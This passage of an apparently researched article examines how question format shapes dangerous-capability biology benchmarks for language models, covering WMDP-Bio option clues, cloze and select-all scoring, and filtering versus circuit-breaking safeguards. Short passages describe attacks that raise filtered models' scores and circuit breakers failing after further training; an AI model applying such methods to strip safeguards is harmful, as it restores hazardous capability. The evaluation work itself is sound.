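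One of Eliasof's control experiments adds to this doubt. The model received the same questions and options with an instruction either to select an answer or just to inspect the text. Relations between options grew by about the same amount in the later layers under both instructions, and the small difference could easily be chance. If these relations came from the model comparing options in order to choose, they should have been clearly stronger when it had to choose. The model might compare options even when not asked to, but the maps can't distinguish such comparison from mere similarity.

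The maps also do not always change when the model's behaviour does. Duplicating a wrong option could lower accuracy sharply while the relations between options hardly changed. The scoring method may have contributed to the drop, because it measured how probable each option's text was given everything before it, and a second copy of a text is easy to predict.

To test whether the states at an option affect the answer, Eliasof copied them between prompts. In the energy item, this would mean replacing "coal" with text of the same length, such as "wind", running the changed prompt, and copying only the states at "wind" into the original prompt. The model then rated "wind" alongside the original options as a continuation of the prompt. In tests with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement became the top choice in 9.9% of cases (95% confidence interval 3% to 18%).

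Even this effect may come largely from having the replacement text's content anywhere in the prompt, which makes the text easier to repeat, rather than from the model treating the text as an option. Copying raised the replacement's score, relative to the best original option, by 3.7 units of log-probability. That was about 3.5 units more than copying the states of an unrelated option, but only about 0.5 more than patching an equally long stretch of the context.

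Independent scoring also predicts this result, because changing what the model has stored about one option should change how much it favours that option. Evidence of comparison would have to come from the model's preferences among the other options. Researchers could copy the states of "wind" over those of "coal" and measure whether the model's preference between "solar" and "oil" changes. Under independent scoring, it should stay the same.

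## What do dangerous-capability scores owe to the options?

Whether a model compares the options or scores each one alone, having them in the prompt can raise its score, including in dangerous-capability evaluations. *Deep Ignorance* examines this effect in unusual detail on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Experts wrote WMDP-Bio's 1,273 four-option questions to cover knowledge related to biological weapons but not itself hazardous.

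O'Brien and colleagues needed a trustworthy score because they were testing a safeguard. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed documents that contained several terms from a list of about 6,000. Their weak filter also used a classifier in the last stage of training, which let harmless documents back in.

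### Answering from the options alone

A program that always picks the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. That is higher than the scores of the models trained with the strong filter (40%) or the weak filter (41%), and only 7 points below the unfiltered model's score (53%). A model could therefore score 46% whether it knows a fair amount of biology or none.

The researchers also gave three larger models a choices-only test. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option in 54.7% of items, Llama 4 Scout in 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B in 50.1%. Memorised answers are unlikely to be the main reason for these scores, because the training data of Llama 3.3, which did best, reportedly end in December 2023, three months before the benchmark came out.

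All three models were right on 405 items, or 32%. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179 items (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273). Many of the same items must have been easy for all three models, as one would expect if those items contain clues.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 items and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. The published figures imply that the three models would get 34%, 29% and 27% of these right without seeing the question. These scores are close to chance partly because the researchers removed items that these same models had answered correctly. Another model might find clues that all three missed.

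### Clues or knowledge?

The table gives accuracy on the full test, on the two groups of items, and on a separate cloze version with 1,076 items. O'Brien and colleagues trained the first three models.

| Model | All 1,273 items | 405 items solved from the options alone | Robust (868 items) | Cloze (1,076 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | near chance |
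| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | near chance |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Removing the 405 items lowered the unfiltered model's score by almost 10 points. This drop can't be attributed entirely to test-taking tricks. *BenchMarker* found that items models can solve from the options alone also tend to be easier in the ordinary test, so removing them makes any test harder.

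Success on the 405 items depends on biology as well as on spotting clues, because scores fell when biology was filtered out of the training data. The strong filter lowered the model's score by 24 points on these items and by 8.5 points on the Robust items, in each case about half of its lead over guessing. The weak filter removed about a third of the lead on the 405 items and half on the Robust ones.

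In one example from *Deep Ignorance*, the correct option is the longest of the four and also the only one that agrees with an ordinary virology textbook. A model could choose it for either reason without seeing the question, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The Robust subset therefore excludes some evidence of knowledge along with the clues.

Other results suggest that a model's score can rise without any gain in correct knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on text in which another model had falsified the biology. They expected this to lower scores, but it often raised them. They suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the items.

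Lack of practice with multiple-choice tests does not explain why the filtered models scored lower. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice examples, both gained about 2 points on the Robust items, and the gap between them stayed the same.

### What remains under cloze scoring

In the cloze version, a model cannot rule out distractors or compare the options' lengths to pick the longest. The unfiltered model's lead over guessing is 28 points on the full test but only 11 under cloze scoring. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the lead falls from 47 points to 21.

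These figures come from different sets of items, since the cloze version leaves out 197 items that supposedly need the list of options, but the missing items cannot account for the drop. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered about 922 of the 1,273 items correctly when it saw the options. Even if it got all 197 excluded items right, it must have answered at least 725 of the other 1,076 correctly, which is 67%. Under cloze scoring, it got 46% on those 1,076 items. Showing the options therefore raised its accuracy by at least 21 points on items that do not need them. The same calculation gives at least 8 points for the unfiltered model.

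Some of this gain is deserved, because cloze scoring also penalises correct answers with unusual wording. Cloze scoring could in principle favour long options too, since the researchers divided each score by the option's length, and later words in a long text are often easy to predict. But that would also have helped the filtered models, which scored near chance.

The format also changes how models compare. When the options are shown, Gemma 3 4B beats the unfiltered model by 8 points on the full test and 9 on the Robust items, but the two are level under cloze scoring. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores highest in the table on the full test, while Tulu 3 8B scores highest under cloze scoring.

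### Do the excluded items really need the list?

The o3 model that sorted the items may have excluded some only because of phrases such as "which of the following". *Deep Ignorance* prints four of the 197 excluded items:

- One asks which of four changes would have the worst effect. It is relational, but independent scoring is enough, as with other superlatives.
- One is the item that ends with "Both A and C". The answer key gives A, so the combined option is only a distractor.
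- One asks which practice is best and why. Each option is a recommendation with enough detail to judge alone.
- One asks which option best describes the role of a mutation. Each option is a complete statement about what the mutation does, so a model can judge it true or false without the others.

The last two look separable, and an evaluator could keep them by changing "which of the following" to "what". Four examples are too few to estimate how many of the 197 excluded items are separable, and o3 may also have kept some items that do need the list. But the excluded items are only 15% of WMDP-Bio. Unless o3 missed a great many, most of the benchmark is separable, so a model could score high on it either by comparing the options or by scoring each one alone.

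### Two safeguards change places

The format also affected which safeguard looked better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which developers apply after a model's main training. Circuit breaking trains the model so that harmful text produces scrambled internal states, while harmless text produces the same states as before. A lower score on WMDP-Bio means a safeguard works better.

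The models with circuit breaking scored lower than the filtered models on the Robust items but higher under cloze scoring. The differences are small, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable overall. But developers who ran only one of these tests could have reached opposite conclusions about which method lowered scores more, depending on the test they chose.

A further experiment suggests a reason. The researchers created 1,000 new questions and supplied a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage, but the models with circuit breaking could not use it well. Filtering keeps a model from learning about the subject, but the model can still read text about it, including the four answer options. It may therefore be able to use clues in the options that a model with circuit breaking cannot process properly.

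Attempts to defeat the safeguards gave a similar result. One type of attack, which disturbs a model's internal states, raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but failed under cloze scoring. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests instead of recovering missing knowledge. Giving both kinds of model a choices-only test would show more directly whether the options favour one safeguard over the other.

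### Tests that ask for every correct statement

Several newer tests do not have a single correct option. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs three of them. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories, and some of its questions include images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with viruses that could be misused. In the format that the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, each question has four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others.

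This format weakens several shortcuts. On an ordinary item, ruling out three options reveals the answer, but here the model must still judge the remaining statements. Picking the longest statement fails whenever more than one is correct. Blind guessing succeeds about 7% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Clues inside a single statement can still help, for example if false statements tend to use words like "always". The items are also separable, so they are no better than WMDP-Bio for testing whether a model compares options.

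Meta used both formats in a private test of knowledge relevant to work with dangerous biological agents. The table shows the results from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, along with scores on public tests and SecureBio's tests. BioLP-Bench is open-ended, and models must find the mistake in a laboratory protocol.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Code World Model |
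|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% | 78.1% |
| Meta's test, one correct option | 71.8% | 71.1% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Meta's test, several correct options | 40.7% | 35.2% | 42.2% | 28.7% |
| MBCT | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% | 32.7% |
| HPCT | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% | 31.2% |
| VCT, questions without images | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% | 23.8% |
| BioLP-Bench | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 17.7% |

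Scores on Meta's own test are 31 to 41 points lower in the version where several options are correct. The two versions contain different questions, and exact-match scoring is much stricter, so the drop does not show that the models know less than scores on the other version suggest. The four models rank in the same order on both.

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP-Bio, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 13 points on the VCT and by 9 on BioLP-Bench. The VCT scores are uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, so the exact size of the VCT lead is doubtful.

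Amazon's tests show the same pattern between two generations of a model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nova Premier scored 84% on WMDP-Bio, 2 points higher than its predecessor. Scores rose more on BioLP-Bench, from 10% to 23%, and on ProtocolQA, which asks how to correct a faulty procedure, from 34% to 48%. ProtocolQA is also multiple-choice, so the format alone doesn't explain why the WMDP-Bio score rose so little. Recalling facts may have been easy for both models.

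Written answers can reveal omissions that no multiple-choice score would. When experts graded Nova Premier's replies to open-ended biology questions, they gave the model 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness.

### Free answers and the November 2026 results

World-Class Biology (WCB), also from SecureBio, has no answer options. Its 96 questions cover research problems that few specialists could solve, and graders check each written answer against a list of points it must include and errors it must avoid.

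Reflection, the company that developed Beam, ran all four SecureBio tests on 13 models with openly available weights. The table compares Beam and the best of the 13 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested before the model's release in April 2026. The expert figures are reference points from the *Beam Model Technical Report*. On some tests, experts answered only questions in their own field.

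| Test | Format | Experts | Beam | Best of the 13 models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select all | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% | 52.0% (with images) |
| MBCT | Select all | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| HPCT | Select all | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 64.7% |
| WCB | Written answer | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 53.2% |

Exact-match scoring makes Beam's lead over experts look larger than it is. If mistakes are independent, Beam's 61% on the HPCT corresponds to judging 88 to 95% of individual statements correctly, depending on how many statements each question has. The experts' 31% corresponds to 75 to 89%. Beam is still ahead for any given number of statements.

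Written answers have their own problems. Reflection had three language models grade the WCB answers by majority vote, and versions of all three were among the 13 models tested. The graders may have favoured answers that resembled their own. Reflection and SecureBio may also have graded differently, so the 5-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the best open model is uncertain.

Refusals affect scores in every question format. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, so it also calculates scores for only the questions that a model answered. Reflection counts refusals on the three select-all tests as wrong answers, so a model can score poorly even if it has the knowledge being tested. Formatting can also lower scores. Some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template in the instructions, and Reflection had to remove it so that its program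 wouldn't record clear answers as missing.

### Which tests still separate models?

WMDP-Bio now does little to distinguish between strong models, which score in the mid-80s. It is still useful for testing small models and safeguards meant to remove knowledge, provided that the evaluator accounts for clues in the options.

Scores on the select-all tests are still far from 100%, but the tests no longer separate the best models well. On the HPCT, which has only 100 questions, the top five of Reflection's 13 models were within 1 point of each other. Scores on the MBCT ranged from 43% to 59%, although five models were within half a point of each other. Beating experts no longer distinguishes models much either, since all 13 did so on the HPCT. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, had already found large improvements across 27 models released up to April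 2025.

WCB seems to leave the most room for improvement. Kimi K3 had the highest score in Reflection's group, 48%, and SecureBio reports 63% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the questions it answered. But removing the options does not guarantee a difficult test. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that models scored between 0.79 and the maximum of 1.00 on long-form virology tasks. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.57 on the VCT, with Mythos Preview highest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, lists the VCT among its tests for the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk.

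Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model in SecureBio's tests to beat every expert on the VCT, and GPT-5.5 was the second. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio ran the full test, which then had 322 questions. The July 2026 version has 279, and Reflection used only the 107 without images, so scores from different reports are hard to compare even when the test has the same name.

For its higher threshold, Anthropic also has people carry out long tasks with a model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the company's November 2026 system card, in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to write research reports. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These tasks have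 no options to eliminate, but their results depend on the graders' judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not cross the threshold, but complains that it is unclear what result would have shown that it did. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

A small trial by Reflection shows that a model can score well on a test but give people little practical help. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory procedure, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten who used Beam and eight of the ten who used Kimi K3 scored zero, although both models had scored about twice as high as experts on the HPCT. Refusals may have contributed, especially for Beam, which refused 65% of high-risk requests in a separate test. The participants also had to work out what to ask and which answers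 to trust, whereas a test gives the model expert questions and, in most formats, the statements to choose from.

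## Which format should a dangerous-capability test use?

The right format depends on whether the evaluator wants to show that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, has it, or can choose well between alternatives. A format that suits one of these claims can be misleading for another.

Official guidance also starts from the claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It asks evaluators to consider whether the item format reflects how people would use the model, and warns that automatic marking can lead them to measure whatever is easy to score.

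The document builds on a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a further NIST draft helps organisations build tests around their own objectives instead of using generic ones.

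The network's guidance covers multiple-choice tests but has no rule for relational items, and NIST lists the effect of task design on benchmark results as an open question. Evaluators therefore have to choose the format themselves.

### Showing that a model lacks knowledge

If a developer has filtered hazardous material out of a model's training data, a low score should mean that the model doesn't know the subject. The main danger is using a format that a model can fail even when it knows the subject, such as "none of the above" items, select-all items with exact-match scoring, or cloze scoring of unusually worded answers.

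Separable items with joint presentation are safer for claiming that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. They show the model the right answer, and any clues in the options can only help it. If it still scores near chance, it probably doesn't recognise the answer. But clues can also raise the score of a model that lacks the knowledge, as with the filtered models that scored about 40% on WMDP-Bio. A choices-only test can show whether this has happened.

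A model may also have knowledge that it doesn't show, for example because it refuses to answer or misunderstands the instructions. The International Network recommends adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do, but on items that don't count toward the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. On a 200-item test, that leaves 40 to 60 items for the final score, and a score near 50% would be uncertain by 13 to 15 points in either direction. An evaluator with a small test would therefore do better to write extra items for tuning.

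Even a well-chosen format can't distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking lowered scores by similar amounts. They then trained the protected models further on ordinary encyclopedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise. The filtered models also held up well against 10,000 steps of training on text about biological threats. Anyone can retrain a model once its weights are published, so if a developer plans to publish them, the evaluator should repeat the test after further training.

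NIST also asks when a model's internal states could make measurements more reliable. If a model outputs wrong letters but its internal states contain a signal for the correct answer, that would suggest the model has the knowledge. Failing to find a signal would prove little, because the evidence for such signals comes from open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, mostly answering without written reasoning.

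### Showing that a model has knowledge

For this claim, the main danger is a format that gives answers away. Free response is the most convincing format because the model has to produce the answer itself. Its weakness is marking, since a program may reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly or accept a vague one. The International Network advises checking automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample.

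Cloze scoring avoids the marking problem and hides the distractors, but it still supplies the text of the right answer. It therefore supports only the weaker claim that the model scores the right answer higher than the alternatives. Select-all items suit a claim about thorough knowledge of a topic, because the model has to assess every statement. Reporting per-statement accuracy alongside exact match shows whether a low exact-match score comes from broad gaps in knowledge or occasional errors.

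### Showing skill at choosing

Someone whose laboratory procedure has failed may have four possible repairs and want to know which is most likely to work. A test of whether a model can help with such decisions should include relational items, because comparison is part of what it should measure.

"Which repair is most likely to work?" tests whether a model chooses well. The model can answer by estimating each repair's chances separately, which doesn't matter if the evaluator only cares about the choice. An evaluator who wants to claim that the model takes the alternatives into account needs stronger items, such as matched odd-one-out sets. Suppose exactly one of three samples is contaminated, and clean samples give similar readings. If samples A, B and C read 5, 9 and 5, the contaminated one is B. If C reads 9 instead, the contaminated one is A, even though A's reading hasn't changed.

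| Claim | Suitable format | Main danger | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the facts | Separable items, joint presentation | Clues make an ignorant model look informed | Choices-only test, and further training if the weights will be public |
| The model finds the right answer plausible without seeing its rivals | Cloze scoring | Unusual wording lowers the score | Correction for length and wording |
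| The model knows a topic thoroughly | Select all that apply | One slip cancels the whole item | Accuracy per statement |
| The model can state the facts unaided | Free response | Marking that is too strict or too lenient | Human marking of a sample |
| The model can choose between alternatives | Relational items | A poor decision rule looks like ignorance | Separate questions about each option |
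| The model helps people carry out a task | Practical task | People might have managed without the model | A comparison group without the model |

### Should test makers remove relational items?

*SuperGPQA* (2025), a test with 26,529 questions from 285 graduate subjects, screens out many relational items. Its developers used language models to check whether any option referred to the others. The prompts told the models to reject "all of the above", "none of the above" and questions about which option is not true, and to flag questions with phrases such as "most likely". Experts then reviewed and revised suspicious questions.

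The stated reason is that such questions can easily have several right answers. *SuperGPQA* averages almost ten options per question, and language models helped write the distractors. One rejected question asks which option incorrectly describes the function of gut movement. The answer key gives "Breaking down large food molecules into smaller molecules", but another option, stimulating enzyme production in the pancreas, is not a function of gut movement either. This is a good reason to check distractors, especially machine-written ones, but not a reason to avoid relational items whose options have been carefully checked.

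*SuperGPQA* also shows how to keep the content of some combined items. One of its questions lists four numbered statements about dance and asks which are correct, with options such as "1,3" and "3,4". Unlike "Both A and C", these options refer to statements in the question, so each is right or wrong regardless of the other options.

This format makes elimination easier than select-all items do. A model that knows only that statement 1 is false can rule out five of the ten listed combinations, which raises its chance of guessing correctly to 20%. If it had to select the correct statements itself, seven combinations would remain, and its chance would be 14%.

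*BenchMarker*, a tool released in February 2026, checks test items against standards from education research. It flags items that appear online, options that give the answer away, and violations of 19 writing rules from a study of nursing exams. The rules discourage "all of the above", "none of the above", options that combine statements, and negatively worded questions. The developers accept that some rules don't always apply, for example when a test uses "none of the above" to see whether a model can abstain.

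Badly written items can distort results. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two of 19 item-writing rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the flawed items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth, a bigger change than when random items were removed. But these results combine violations of all 19 rules, and the most common problems were unclear wording and implausible wrong options, so the results support careful editing much more than a ban on relational items.

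Removing relational items also narrows what a test covers. Without "which is the most...?" questions, it may miss the ability to set priorities. Without "none of the above", it can't measure whether a model notices that every proposed answer is wrong, which could matter to someone with a flawed plan. A test of practical judgement needs to cover both abilities, though a test for missing knowledge does not.

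Rewriting relational items as separable ones would keep more of the content, but it can introduce new errors. When *BenchMarker* used GPT-5.2 to repair flawed items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the items gained a new error. Adding distractors to MMLU to make MMLU-Pro seems to have caused a similar problem. *BenchMarker* flagged 22% of MMLU-Pro items as having more than one correct answer, compared with 10% of MMLU items. In one case, the right answer was "zero" and a new distractor, "does not change", meant the same thing.

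For most dangerous-capability tests, designers should keep well-written relational items and report the results on them separately, so that readers interested only in factual knowledge can ignore them.

### A procedure for comparing formats

The evaluator first labels each item as relational if changing the other options could make a right option wrong, and as separable otherwise. A language model can do a first pass, but a person should check the labels. In *BenchMarker*'s validation, the best single model agreed with human labels on the writing rules 82% of the time, while calling every item flawless would have matched them 74% of the time.

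The next step is to report accuracy separately for the two groups. A gap may only mean that one group contains harder questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the uncertainty in a model's score. NIST illustrates it with results from 22 models on three benchmarks. The evaluator also needs matched versions of the questions, because difficulty estimates alone aren't enough to tell whether a question is hard because of its subject or its format.

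Matched versions ask about the same fact in different formats, which not every item allows. The screening instructions in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* favour questions with a definite answer, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and exclude options that form a natural progression. Both versions should also cover the same items. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used all 1,003 questions in the original version of their Spanish university exam but 950 in the "none" version. The difference is small, but dropping the extra 53 from the original would have made the comparison cleaner.

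A "none of the above" or "all of the above" version needs items where the phrase is wrong as well as items where it is right. A simple measure of discrimination is how often a model picks the phrase when it is right minus how often it picks it when it is wrong. In Ram and Qian's tests, ChatGPT scored 40 points on this measure for "none of the above" and 17 for "all of the above", so its choice of "none of the above" was more informative, although it picked "all of the above" more reliably when each phrase was the right answer.

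Averaging a model's results over different option orders reduces the effect of position. With four options, rotating the list puts the correct answer in each place once, so a model that always picks A will average 25%. Relational items need more care, because "all of the above" has to stay last and "Both A and C" needs new letters after each rotation. Rotation also conflicts with the rule in *BenchMarker* that numerical options should be in order.

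Finally, a choices-only test shows how often models can find the answer without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* also asks models to guess the missing question, and counts an item as having a shortcut only if they choose correctly but guess a different question. On TruthfulQA, models solved 83% of the items without the question, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts. An evaluator should report both figures, because the higher one shows how often the options are enough to find the answer and the lower one shows how many items probably need repair.

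### An example with 200 items

Suppose a test has 200 four-option items on a hazardous subject. In 160 of them, the separable items, the correct answer is listed. In the other 40, the correct answer is "none of the above". A model correctly answers 112 of the separable items and 10 of the "none" items.

Some of these answers may be lucky guesses. The usual correction estimates the share *k* of answers that the model knows from its accuracy *p* and the chance *c* that a blind guess succeeds:

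$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

With four options, *c* is 0.25. An accuracy of 70% on the separable items becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60%, and 25% on the "none" items becomes zero. The evaluator then runs three more tests: the 40 "none" items with the correct option restored, the 160 separable items without their questions, and the same 160 items as open questions, for which *c* is close to zero.

| Version | Correct answers | Accuracy | After correction |
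|---|---|---|---|
| Separable items | 112 of 160 | 70% | 60% |
| "None of the above" items | 10 of 40 | 25% | 0% |
| Whole test | 122 of 200 | 61% | 48% |
| "None" items with the correct option restored | 28 of 40 | 70% | 60% |
| Separable items without the question | 72 of 160 | 45% | 27% |
| Separable items as open questions | 48 of 160 | 30% | 30% |

If the evaluator had run only the "none" items, the model would have appeared to know nothing. The gap between the two formats is too large to be chance, since the 25% score on the "none" items is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction and the 70% score on the others by about 7. A difference in the facts tested doesn't explain the gap either, because the model did just as well on the 40 "none" items as on the others once the correct option was restored. The low score therefore reflects the format, and a claim that the model lacks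 the knowledge would be false.

The open questions support the strongest positive claim, that the model can produce about 30% of the answers unaided. The multiple-choice figure of 60% is harder to interpret because the options alone are enough to reach 45% accuracy. Using that choices-only accuracy as *c* lowers the 60% to (0.70 − 0.45)/0.55 = 45%. This adjustment is rough, since a model may need knowledge of the subject to answer from the options alone. A careful report would give the results for both formats instead of the overall 48%, which depends mainly on the test's mix of formats.

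The correction also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two distractors on every item and then guesses scores 50%, or 33% after correction, without being sure of any answer. On "none" items, a model that never picks the phrase scores zero, which the correction turns into −33%. A negative score suggests that the model isn't guessing evenly among the options.

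None of these results show whether the model can compare options. An evaluator who wants to test that would need to add items such as the matched sets of samples.

### What written tests can't settle

How much a model helps people cause harm depends on what they could do without it. The International Network describes human uplift studies, which compare people using a model with people using ordinary means such as internet search, but its guidance on automated tests doesn't cover them. A written test involves no such comparison. A model might answer every question correctly and add little because the same facts are easy to find, or it might score modestly and still help a great deal by spotting the one mistake that keeps a person's plan from working.

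A closed-book test also leaves out information that a model can look up. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, while the ability to assist with biological weapons may also require understanding images and using tools. Their filtered models could still use facts from a supplied passage, so they might do much better with a search tool. But a person could use the search tool directly, so the model might add little. Only a trial with people can show how much the model adds beyond the search tool.

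Such trials are slow and expensive, but evaluators can run written tests on every new model and use the results to decide which models need a trial. A low score is a good reason to skip the trial only if the format made it easy to score well, the evaluator tried seriously to bring out the model's abilities, and the model had the same tools during the test that its users will have.
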